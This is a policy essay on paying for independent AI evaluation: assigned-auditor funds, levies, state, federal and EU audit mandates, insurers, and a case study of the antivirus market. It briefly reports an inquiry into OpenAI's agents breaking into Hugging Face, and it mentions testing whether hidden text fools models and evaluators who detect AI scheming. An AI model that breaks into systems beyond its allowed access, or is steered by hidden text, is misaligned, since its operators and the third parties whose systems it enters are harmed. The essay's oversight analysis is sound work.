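A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States can't shop around for a regulator, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the only one it can go to. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help to fund the FDA's reviews. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand, which gives the companies a say in how fast the reviewers should work.

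Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person, at the firm's expense. When the regulator appoints the expert, the firm pays for a reviewer it didn't choose, and the arrangement requires no permanent fund. This could suit AI incidents, which are hard to predict. It suits routine evaluation less well, because the regulator first has to suspect a problem.

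The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board has trustees who serve fixed terms and must consent before anyone can end a Board member's contract. This is a useful protection because Meta cannot dismiss a critic on its own. Meta still decides how much to add to the trust, and a compulsory fee would remove that choice.

### Why nobody assigns credit raters

The United States came close to assigning evaluators on a large scale after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would choose which credit rating agency rated each new structured security. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with section 939F, which told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate.

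A December 2012 report by the SEC's staff described the Senate's board and some alternatives, including a stronger version of an existing rule that made banks share data with agencies they had not hired. The staff recommended a public roundtable. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never wrote the assignment rule.

Part of the reason was that assignment had problems. Any guaranteed fee may weaken an agency's incentive to be accurate, and investors might have assumed that the government approved of an assigned agency's ratings. The board would also have needed a way to reward accurate agencies, but accuracy is hard to judge when a structured security can take years to default and some never do.

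The wording of the law probably mattered at least as much. Section 939F left the decision to the SEC and set no date for a final rule, so doing nothing was the easiest course. By 2013 the market for new subprime securities had largely disappeared, and so had much of the pressure to act. If Congress had created the board directly, the rating agencies would have had to persuade Congress to repeal a law instead of persuading the SEC to wait.

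In the same year, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Assigned evaluators for AI would therefore have almost no precedent.

### Two proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors against minimum standards. The government would oversee the auditors directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees, some of which would help new auditing firms enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor.

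The Federation prefers supervised private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes it harder for them to judge technical questions neutrally. The argument has some merit, but it also applies to the clearinghouse, which would decide who may audit and who gets the work.

Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed plan in November 2026. They would give the work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public body has designated to assess AI systems. An evaluation would go through these steps:

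1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an outside evaluation, and the law makes companies pay in advance.
2. A designation body decides which evaluators qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator holds the money.
3. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. A committee rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualify, they can take turns or compete.
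5. The company can object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
6. The fund pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. The administrator does not see the findings, so it cannot reward or punish them.
7. If the company disputes the result, the fund can pay another IVO to review it.

Both proposals take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a looser version of the IVO idea, in which licensed verifiers compete and companies opt in. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick among licensed verifiers recreates the conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory insurance instead.

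The most important difference between the clearinghouse and the IVO fund is that developers could decline to join the clearinghouse. If five developers each paid it $20 million a year and one left after a harsh report, the other four would have to pay $25 million each to keep the same budget, which would give the next unhappy member another reason to leave. The clearinghouse would know this when it assigned an auditor with a reputation for harsh reports. Developers with the most doubtful models might never join.

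An opt-in scheme has advantages too. Companies are less likely to fight a fee they can refuse, so Congress might pass it sooner, and the clearinghouse could learn how to assign auditors before anyone had to use it. Public pressure has already led Anthropic and OpenAI to accept outside evaluators without being legally required to. But that pressure may fade, and a developer could pay the fee during a scandal and leave once people lost interest.

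Voluntary funds can also raise competition law problems, because they involve rivals pooling money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggested reducing that risk by having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A compulsory fee should carry less risk, since companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with one another.

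### What a small levy would raise

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised $17 million from Anthropic that quarter, or $68 million a year at the same rate. It would have increased Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, which was $567 million, by about 3 percent.

Few evaluators publish their budgets, but $68 million is a lot compared with the figures that are public. AVERI raised $7.5 million for its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reported. The levy would raise nine times as much every year, and nearly seven times what Congress allowed for the American government's centre in 2024. It would also make free model credits less important. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into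 Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for, and the levy would raise 170 times that amount each year.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide such a fund into five accounts but do not say how much each should get. The shares below are only an illustration.

| Account | What it would pay for | Assumed share | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations by assigned IVOs | 50% | $34.0 million |
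| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings | 20% | $13.6 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants | 15% | $10.2 million |
| Public reporting | Combined findings from many evaluations | 5% | $3.4 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | 10% | $6.8 million |

The first account would pay for 17 evaluations at $2 million each. Alternatively, it could pay for five embedded teams of six people at $1 million per person, matching what a developer might offer, and have $4 million left for computing and travel. The levy would raise only about a third of the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest, on average, in their partnership. A fund of this size could support a serious group of independent evaluators, but developers could still outspend it.

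Income from a levy on revenue would also be unpredictable. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the levy would have raised $1.4 million, not enough for one $2 million evaluation. Revenue could fall just as quickly if customers moved to a rival. The fund would need savings, or evaluators would have to hire and lay off staff as its income rose and fell.

Google would be harder to charge than Anthropic, because it earns most of its money from advertising and builds AI into products such as search. A levy on all its revenue would cover businesses that have little to do with AI models, while a levy on AI revenue would encourage it to classify that revenue as something else. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this by basing fees on the expected work, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes. That seems fairer, but the fund would have to predict how hard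 each model will be to test, and companies would have a reason to argue that their models are easy to test.

### Where a fund could go wrong

When a fund has only a handful of large payers, each has a strong reason to influence it. They could not choose their evaluators, but they could lobby over the fund's budget, its accreditation standards and who runs it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. A weak evaluation from an official fund might do more harm than one a developer had bought, because people would trust it more.

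Kalkar and colleagues would bar both companies and IVOs from governing the fund. A public body would approve its budget, and an outside firm would audit its accounts each year. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, has a related safeguard. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the funders.

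A board funded by a compulsory fee can still decide to check less closely. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed to withdraw some of the standards it adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls. That rule may have cost more than it was worth, and the proposal does not prove that the industry has captured the board. For AI, Congress could limit such changes by writing some minimums into the law, such as the share of evaluations that a second team must repeat.

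Repeat tests also matter because an evaluator that is paid whatever it finds, and gets its next assignment by rotation, may do the minimum. An evaluator with a $2 million contract might save $500,000 by skipping the most difficult tests. If the fund repeats one evaluation in five and always catches the omission, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make cheating unprofitable. Taking back the whole fee would create an expected loss of only $400,000, so the evaluator must also stand to lose future work.

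Under the IVO plan, an evaluator is paid if it uses certified staff and follows its approved plan. This guards against skipped work but does not reward an evaluator for getting the right answer. Gujarat's accuracy pay rewarded auditors for correct results without paying them more for finding pollution, so it would comply with the IVO plan's ban on bonuses for discovering failures. It could work for AI where a second team can run the same test, for example on how often hidden text fools a model. It would be much harder to use for judging whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously. For such questions, the best available check may be the AI Evaluator Forum's suggestion to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

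Another difficulty with random assignment in AI is that evaluators are not interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants by standard methods, but a random draw among AI evaluators could send specialists in detecting AI scheming to assess a children's tutoring program. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that knowledge of the field where a model is used matters as much as technical skill, since the same model may handle customer complaints at one company and medical recommendations at another.

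The fund could draw only from evaluators with the right expertise, as the IVO plan in effect does. But if only four groups can assess a given risk and two of them have staff with close ties to the developer, random assignment would have only two groups to choose from. Paying to train new evaluators would help, but slowly. Frequent rotation would also waste effort when an evaluator needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues made this point about financial auditors and suggested that assignments in complex settings might last longer than a year.

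Developers will object most strongly to letting in people they did not choose. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and a single leak could cost the developer far more than any levy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the evaluation team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. In the IVO plan, the designation body checks each IVO's security and staff, and an IVO that mishandles secrets can lose its designation and face legal action.

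These precautions address a reasonable worry, but a developer could also use them to cause delay, objecting to one evaluator's computers and another's former employer until few candidates remained. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. If evidence were still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by refusing access. Under an opt-in scheme, however, a developer that disliked the arbitrator's decision could leave.

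## Demand created by law or by insurers

A mandate is a legal duty to obtain or pay for an outside check or service. It creates paying customers even where nobody wants the product, and a developer cannot withdraw from an evaluation that the law requires it to buy. Insurers can create demand without a mandate by charging more or refusing cover until a customer accepts a check.

### Disclose, obtain or pass

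Legal duties about outside checks come in three strengths. Under a duty to disclose, a developer must tell the public whether an outsider tested its model. It can comply by truthfully saying no, so this is not strictly a mandate for outside testing. Under a duty to obtain, the developer must hire someone to check the model but may keep selling it after a bad report. Under a duty to pass, the developer can't sell the model until the report is good enough.

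California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same template. The legislature first passed it with an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that this was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

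Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a third party for an annual audit, starting 1 January 2028. This duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

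Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that promises little has fewer commitments to break. The developer also redacts the audit report before sending it to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to the full version, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, paying the fine for skipping the first one could be cheaper than buying it, though a well-known developer would probably find the embarrassment worse than the fine.

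The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do the work themselves. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also commits its signatories to using qualified outside evaluators. A signatory may skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But signatories use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate the Act.

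Some states want a supply of evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge market rates to the companies it assesses. A companion law creates a state registry for AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has launched a pilot with up to five IVOs, Virginia has ordered a study, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

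A voluntary check can still attract buyers if it helps them in court. In California, a completed audit will be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Connecticut offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If an audit cut a company's chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit from 10 percent to 7 percent, it would be worth $1.5 million to the company, whether or not it made the product safer.

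The strongest American proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two levels of duty. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

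After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to explain its plans, and the IVO would then give its opinion of them. The model could stay on sale in the meantime. But if an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill therefore requires developers to obtain a report and, in an emergency, comes close to requiring them to pass. The bill would also fine developers up to $1 million a day for violations, so ignoring the IVO requirement for a year could cost $365 million.

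OpenAI supports a measure that would require independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A coalition also asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits under government standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). This support has not been enough so far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published a non-binding outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

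| Rule | Duty concerning outside checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclose | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Obtain, with exceptions, for developers that signed | In use |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclose | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Obtain, every year | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None; the state designates IVOs | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
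| Connecticut HB 5222 | None; a check can help in court | Enacted as a pilot |
| FRONTIER Act | Obtain; the government can suspend a model in an emergency | Bill in Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Obtain | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

No American law now in force obliges a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator. The White House accord is voluntary.

### Selling permission

A mandate gives evaluators customers, but it can also change what those customers are buying. In 1999, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences", because regulations restricted which bonds some investors could hold. An issuer needed the rating even if it contained no new information for investors.

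A company that sells information should lose customers when it is badly wrong, but it can keep them as long as its product still gives them regulatory permission. Moody's and S&P rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and issuers kept buying their ratings. The regulatory licence may also help explain why Moody's income from company ratings recovered so quickly after the mortgage crisis.

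A legal duty to obtain an audit creates demand for cheap audits. Suppose one auditor charges $2 million to test a developer's safeguards, while another reads the policies, interviews two managers and charges $200,000. If both reports satisfy the law, a developer that only wants to comply will hire the cheaper auditor. The careful auditor must then do less work or lose the client. Something similar happened under Gujarat's old system, where most factories paid too little for a proper audit.

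A duty to pass also creates demand for lenient checks. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day. If a failed check stopped all its sales for two weeks, it would lose about $2.6 billion. No evaluator's fee comes near that, so the developer would gladly pay a lot for an evaluator that looked thorough and reliably passed it.

An audit mandate can create little demand for audits if it is weakly enforced. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. When researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but the law leaves each employer to judge whether its software is covered, so outsiders could not tell which employers were breaking the law.

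Congress responded to the rating agencies' regulatory licence in 2010 by telling federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The federal agencies could do this because they had other measures of a bond's risk. AI regulators have no obvious substitute for evaluations, so they need to make evaluations harder to fake.

Minimum standards would rule out the $200,000 audit, but nobody has yet agreed on what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A law that specified today's tests could soon force evaluators to run obsolete ones. This is the main argument for licensing private evaluators and letting them improve their methods, an approach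 Fathom supports.

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on the threat that an IVO will lose its licence. This would happen if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. IVOs therefore have a reason to record the problems they find. The government could order a second assessment at any time to check the first one's findings, so the threat does not depend on a disaster. Reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could see the unredacted version. Illinois has none of these protections.

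How well the threat works would depend on how often government officials order a second look, which the bill leaves up to them. The standard is also vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO that wanted to please a client could estimate the benefits generously, and the estimate would be hard to prove wrong.

The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small evaluator might refuse the work, since one judgment could bankrupt it. But Partnoy saw the rating agencies' protection from lawsuits as part of the problem, because an agency selling permission had little to fear from being careless.

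Developers would also choose their own evaluators. The Foundation for American Innovation says a very large developer would retain a licensed IVO "of its choice", and Illinois likewise leaves the hiring to the developer. A compulsory fund that assigned evaluators would remove this incentive for them to be lenient. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would instead report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry, so Congress would at least find out if they were not.

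### What Europe's platform rules produced

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a trend that includes the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform picks the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

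The first reports appeared in November 2024. Large accounting firms wrote most of them, and several platforms received negative opinions. So auditors can give negative opinions of platforms that choose and pay them, at least when the law requires the platforms to obtain an audit. A platform that receives a negative opinion can keep operating, but within a month it must provide a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. Failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, which probably reduces the stigma.

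The auditors could answer questions such as whether a platform had a working complaints system more reliably than whether its recommendations harmed children, for which they had no agreed measure. Some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out some of the most contested issues. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened almost a year before the first audits were published, so the audits did not prompt that investigation. They may still have led platforms to fix some problems quietly.

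The DSA also creates demand for outside review of individual moderation decisions. A user whose post a platform has removed can take the dispute to a private body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, and normally cannot recover its own costs from the user if it wins. The body may charge the platform no more than the case costs to handle.

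Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, opened in late 2024 with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. At launch, it charged platforms €95 per case and users €5. In its first ten months or so, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, found about 3,300 of them eligible and decided some 1,500. Even if it had collected €95 on every eligible case, it would have raised only about €314,000, too little to employ many lawyers. The legal right to charge platforms therefore did not make the body self-supporting immediately.

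About three-quarters of those decisions went against the platform. Many were default decisions, which the Appeals Centre issued because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Across all the certified bodies, the Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and users won 52 percent of the closed cases.

Platforms and users each have grounds to complain about the other's incentives. The user chooses the body, which earns a fee only if users bring it cases, so it has a reason to build a reputation for siding with them. This reverses the incentive in issuer-pays, because the platform pays but its opponent picks the judge. The platform does not have to obey the decision, so it can withhold the content from the body, lose by default and still leave the post down. A regulator can withdraw a biased body's certificate, but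 users gain little from a fair body if platforms ignore its decisions.

### Insurers as buyers

Fire insurers created Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the best-known testing organisations, without a statute requiring it. Insurers worried that electric lighting, which was still new, would start fires at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected the wiring there, opened the laboratory that became UL the following year with insurers' backing.

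Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy, so UL, like the rating agencies, was paid by the companies whose products it judged. But the insurers behind UL had a reason to keep it strict, because they would have had to pay for fires caused by dangerous products it approved. Bond investors, who were scattered and often trusting, never put the same pressure on the rating agencies. UL's task was also easier than an AI evaluator's. It could test a wire by overheating it in an afternoon, and the result stayed useful because the manufacturer would sell the same wire for years.

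Cyber insurance has a more mixed record. Economists had hoped that insurers would make businesses improve their security by charging careless ones more. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, concluded that insurers had so far done little of this. They were competing for customers in a growing market, and an insurer that asked difficult questions could lose the sale to one that asked fewer.

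As ransomware spread, American cyber insurers' losses rose from about 45 percent of premiums in 2019 to 68 percent in 2020, according to the insurance-rating company AM Best. Insurers responded by raising prices and requiring precautions such as backups and a second login step. AI insurers might similarly do little to improve safety until claims arrive in large numbers.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded partly by former staff of Anthropic and METR, is trying to apply UL's approach to AI agents. Its AIUC-1 standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Outside auditors check whether an agent meets the standard. Technical tests are repeated at least every quarter, which suits products that change often much better than a yearly audit does. A certified company can use its certification to get insurance.

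AIUC's independence depends partly on who bears the losses. If AIUC pays a share of the claims, it loses money by certifying a bad agent. If other insurers carry the risk and AIUC earns a commission on each policy, it gains by certifying more agents. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, was also an early investor in AIUC. His stake is personal and does not make AIUC developer-owned, but a customer comparing agents built on different companies' models ought to know about it.

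Other insurers are reducing their exposure. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Exclusions may push businesses towards specialist policies that require a check of their AI, but a business that goes without cover has no insurer to require one.

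Whether an insurer wants an accurate check of AI agents depends on the kind of loss it covers. Suppose it insures 1,000 businesses, each with a 5 percent chance per year that an AI agent causes a $200,000 loss. It can expect 50 claims a year, costing $10 million. If a good check cuts the risk to 4 percent, the insurer saves $2 million a year. It can also tell whether the check works, because over four years it should see about 160 claims instead of 200, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer would soon stop using an evaluator that certified bad agents.

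Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $1 million. An evaluation that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would refuse to pay $2 million for it. The insurer also couldn't learn from experience whether the evaluation works, because even if it were worthless, there is a 98 percent chance that no catastrophe would occur in 20 years.

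Simultaneous losses are another problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. If the 1,000 businesses in the first example all ran their agents on the same model, one flaw could cost the insurer $200 million in a week, 20 times its expected claims for the year. An insurer worried about this has a reason to check the model carefully, but excluding the risk from its policies is cheaper.

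The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more from public funds. The Institute for Law and AI proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, which would give insurers more reason to inspect them, but only for losses up to the policy limit. With a $1 billion limit, 99 percent of the $100 billion loss would still fall on the developer, the victims and taxpayers. Because the developer might go bankrupt long before paying its share, the state would have the strongest reason to buy the evaluation.

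## Antivirus software and the free version built into Windows

Antivirus software is the best-known protective layer that users paid for themselves. No law or insurer required households to buy it, but they did for about twenty years, partly because they could see the harm viruses caused. A virus might delete files, severely slow the computer or fill the screen with advertisements. The buyer also got most of the benefit, since a copy of Norton protected only the computer it ran on.

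Windows was also open enough for outsiders to build antivirus software, because it let another company's program read every file and stop other programs from running. Apple doesn't allow this on the iPhone, so nobody could sell a comparable virus scanner for it, no matter how much users would have paid.

### From licences to user data

Antivirus companies first sold licences. New viruses soon made an old copy useless, so the companies began charging for a year of updates at a time, and renewals became their steadiest income. Some of that income came from customers who hadn't noticed that their subscriptions were renewing. In 2009 Symantec, the maker of Norton, and its rival McAfee each paid $375,000 to settle complaints by New York's attorney general that they had renewed subscriptions without telling customers clearly enough.

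Antivirus companies also paid computer makers such as Dell and HP to install trial versions on new machines. If a company pays $3 per computer and one buyer in ten subscribes, it spends $30 per subscriber, which it can recover within a year or two. But the computer maker chooses the program, and it may care more about the $3 than about how many viruses the program catches.

Avast, AVG and Avira instead gave away a basic version, hoping that some users would pay for a better one. Gen Digital, which now owns all three brands as well as Norton, says in 3BL's *Gen* that it serves nearly 500 million users. According to Quartr's *Gen Digital (GEN) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), it has 81 million paying customers, or about one user in six. Both figures include people who use its other products, such as identity protection.

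A free user who never upgrades still costs money, and Avast found someone else to pay.

### Avast and Jumpshot

In 2013 Avast, a Czech company, bought a small competitor named Jumpshot, and the next year it turned Jumpshot into a data business. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Avast's antivirus programs and browser extensions recorded the pages people visited and the terms they searched for. Jumpshot sold these records to more than 100 customers between 2014 and January 2020.

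Many of the data feeds listed each page a user visited, the exact time, the type of device and the city. Avast removed some identifying details first, but most feeds included a permanent code for each browser, so a buyer could follow one person from site to site. In December 2017 the advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for data on every click by half of Jumpshot's users in six countries. Omnicom could also match the codes to other companies' records on the same people.

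Avast was meanwhile advertising its extension as a way to block "annoying tracking cookies". Until 2018 its privacy policy did not mention that it passed browsing records to outside buyers. Avast told paying customers that the premium versions would remove advertising, but Jumpshot sold their records too.

Jumpshot advertised data on more than 100 million people, and the FTC put its gross revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, so it earned less than a dollar per person over six years. Many users would surely have paid a dollar to keep their browsing private, but most didn't know their browsing data was being sold.

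Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after the FTC demanded information. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Avast from selling browsing data from its products for advertising, and required it to delete Jumpshot's data and tell the buyers to do the same. It also requires an outside assessor to examine Avast's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Avast proposes the assessor, but an FTC official can reject the choice, and the assessor may not rely mainly on what Avast's managers say.

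Avast also paid $16.5 million, the FTC announced when it finalized the order. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but said that it disagreed with them in a statement reproduced in Security Affairs' *FTC charged Avast with selling users’ browsing data to advertising companies*. Refunds began in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *FTC sends $15.3 million in refunds to Avast antivirus customers*. The FTC sent 103,152 payments, averaging about $148, to people who had bought Avast's software and filed a claim, but nothing to people who had used only the free version.

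The same problem could arise with a user-side intermediary for AI. It has to see much of what a person does in order to protect them, and it could also have other customers even if that person pays for a subscription.

### Why a better product can stop selling

Microsoft first charged for protection, selling a security package called Windows Live OneCare for $49.95 a year from 2006. In 2009 it replaced OneCare with a free download. Since Windows 8 in 2012, it has bundled antivirus with Windows at no separate price and switched it on by default.

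Suppose a user values basic protection at $30 a year. An outside vendor's product, which costs $10 a year to supply, gives her that protection plus extra quality worth $8. Before Microsoft includes its own antivirus in Windows, the product is worth $38 to her, so any price between $10 and $38 leaves her and the vendor better off. At $25, she gains $13 and the vendor gains $15.

Once Windows includes basic protection, she already has the $30 benefit, and the outside product adds only $8. She won't pay more than $8 and the vendor can't supply it for less than $10, so she doesn't buy it. The outside product is as good and as cheap as before, and still better than Microsoft's, but the vendor must now recover its whole cost from the difference in quality.

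The user is better off, at least at first, because she gets $30 of protection at no extra charge, where she used to gain $13. If it costs Microsoft almost nothing to protect one more computer, the outcome is also efficient, because nobody spends $10 to provide an extra $8 of quality. Microsoft still pays its virus researchers, and Windows customers cover that cost whether or not they want the antivirus.

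The longer-run effect is harder to judge. If Microsoft neglected its antivirus and its value to her fell to $15, the outside product would add $23 and could sell again if the vendor was still in business. She may also have misjudged the extra quality. If the outside product would save her $20 a year in damage, she is turning down something worth buying, and she has no easy way to find out.

### What the vendors did next

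Consumer vendors have survived, which they would not have done if every user were like the one in the example. Gen reported quarterly revenue of $1.34 billion in August 2026, and its number of paying customers had risen for 11 quarters in a row. Its profit for the following quarter was $287 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Gen Digital Inc. Profit Rises In Q2* (2026).

Some of these customers presumably think the extra quality is worth the price. Others may not know that Windows already includes antivirus, or may have forgotten that their subscription renews automatically. Vendors have also added things that Windows doesn't provide, such as identity-theft insurance, so Gen's customer count doesn't show how many people would still pay for virus protection alone.

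Gen's fastest growth has come from outside antivirus. In the autumn of 2025, revenue from its security segment rose 3 percent from a year earlier to $814 million, while revenue from its other segment rose 119 percent to $406 million, Zacks reported. Much of that increase came from its purchase of the personal finance company MoneyLion. Gen Digital's *Norton LifeLock Benefit Solutions Introduces Norton Money Workplace* (2026) announced a new employee benefit. Gen's shares fell steeply on reports that it had approached GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, but then partly recovered, according to International Business Times' *Gen Digital Stock Jumps Nearly 7% as Norton Owner Rebounds* (2026).

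The vendors also merged. Avast bought AVG in 2016. In 2019 Symantec sold its business division to the chip company Broadcom for $10.7 billion and kept the Norton consumer products. It later bought Avira, then Avast, and renamed itself Gen, which now owns the Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira brands. Britain's competition authority allowed the Avast purchase in 2022 partly because Microsoft's free built-in antivirus, which had taken customers from the independent vendors, had become a serious competitor.

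Security for businesses kept growing because the extra quality is worth much more to a company. Suppose a firm with 1,000 computers uses the protection included in Windows and has a 4 percent chance each year of a break-in costing $5 million. If an outside product cuts the chance to 2 percent, it saves the firm $100,000 a year on average, or $100 per computer. A vendor could charge $60 per computer a year and still make the sale. Businesses also want staff to watch for attacks at night and a single screen that shows every machine, and an ordinary copy of Windows includes neither.

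CrowdStrike sells mainly to businesses, and its revenue rose from $481 million in its 2020 financial year to almost $4 billion in its 2025 financial year. Microsoft competes for the same customers with paid products, and said in early 2023 that its security business was bringing in more than $20 billion a year. It gives households basic protection for Windows and charges companies for additional protection.

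### Who may enter the kernel

The kernel is the core of Windows and controls memory, files and every other program. Security software that runs there can see almost everything and is hard for an attacker to switch off. But a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* explains that early antivirus products altered the kernel's own code because Microsoft offered no official way to get the information they needed. In 2006 Microsoft blocked such alterations in the 64-bit version of Windows Vista, arguing that they made Windows unstable and that malware used the same technique. Symantec and McAfee accused Microsoft of shutting out competitors just as it began selling OneCare.

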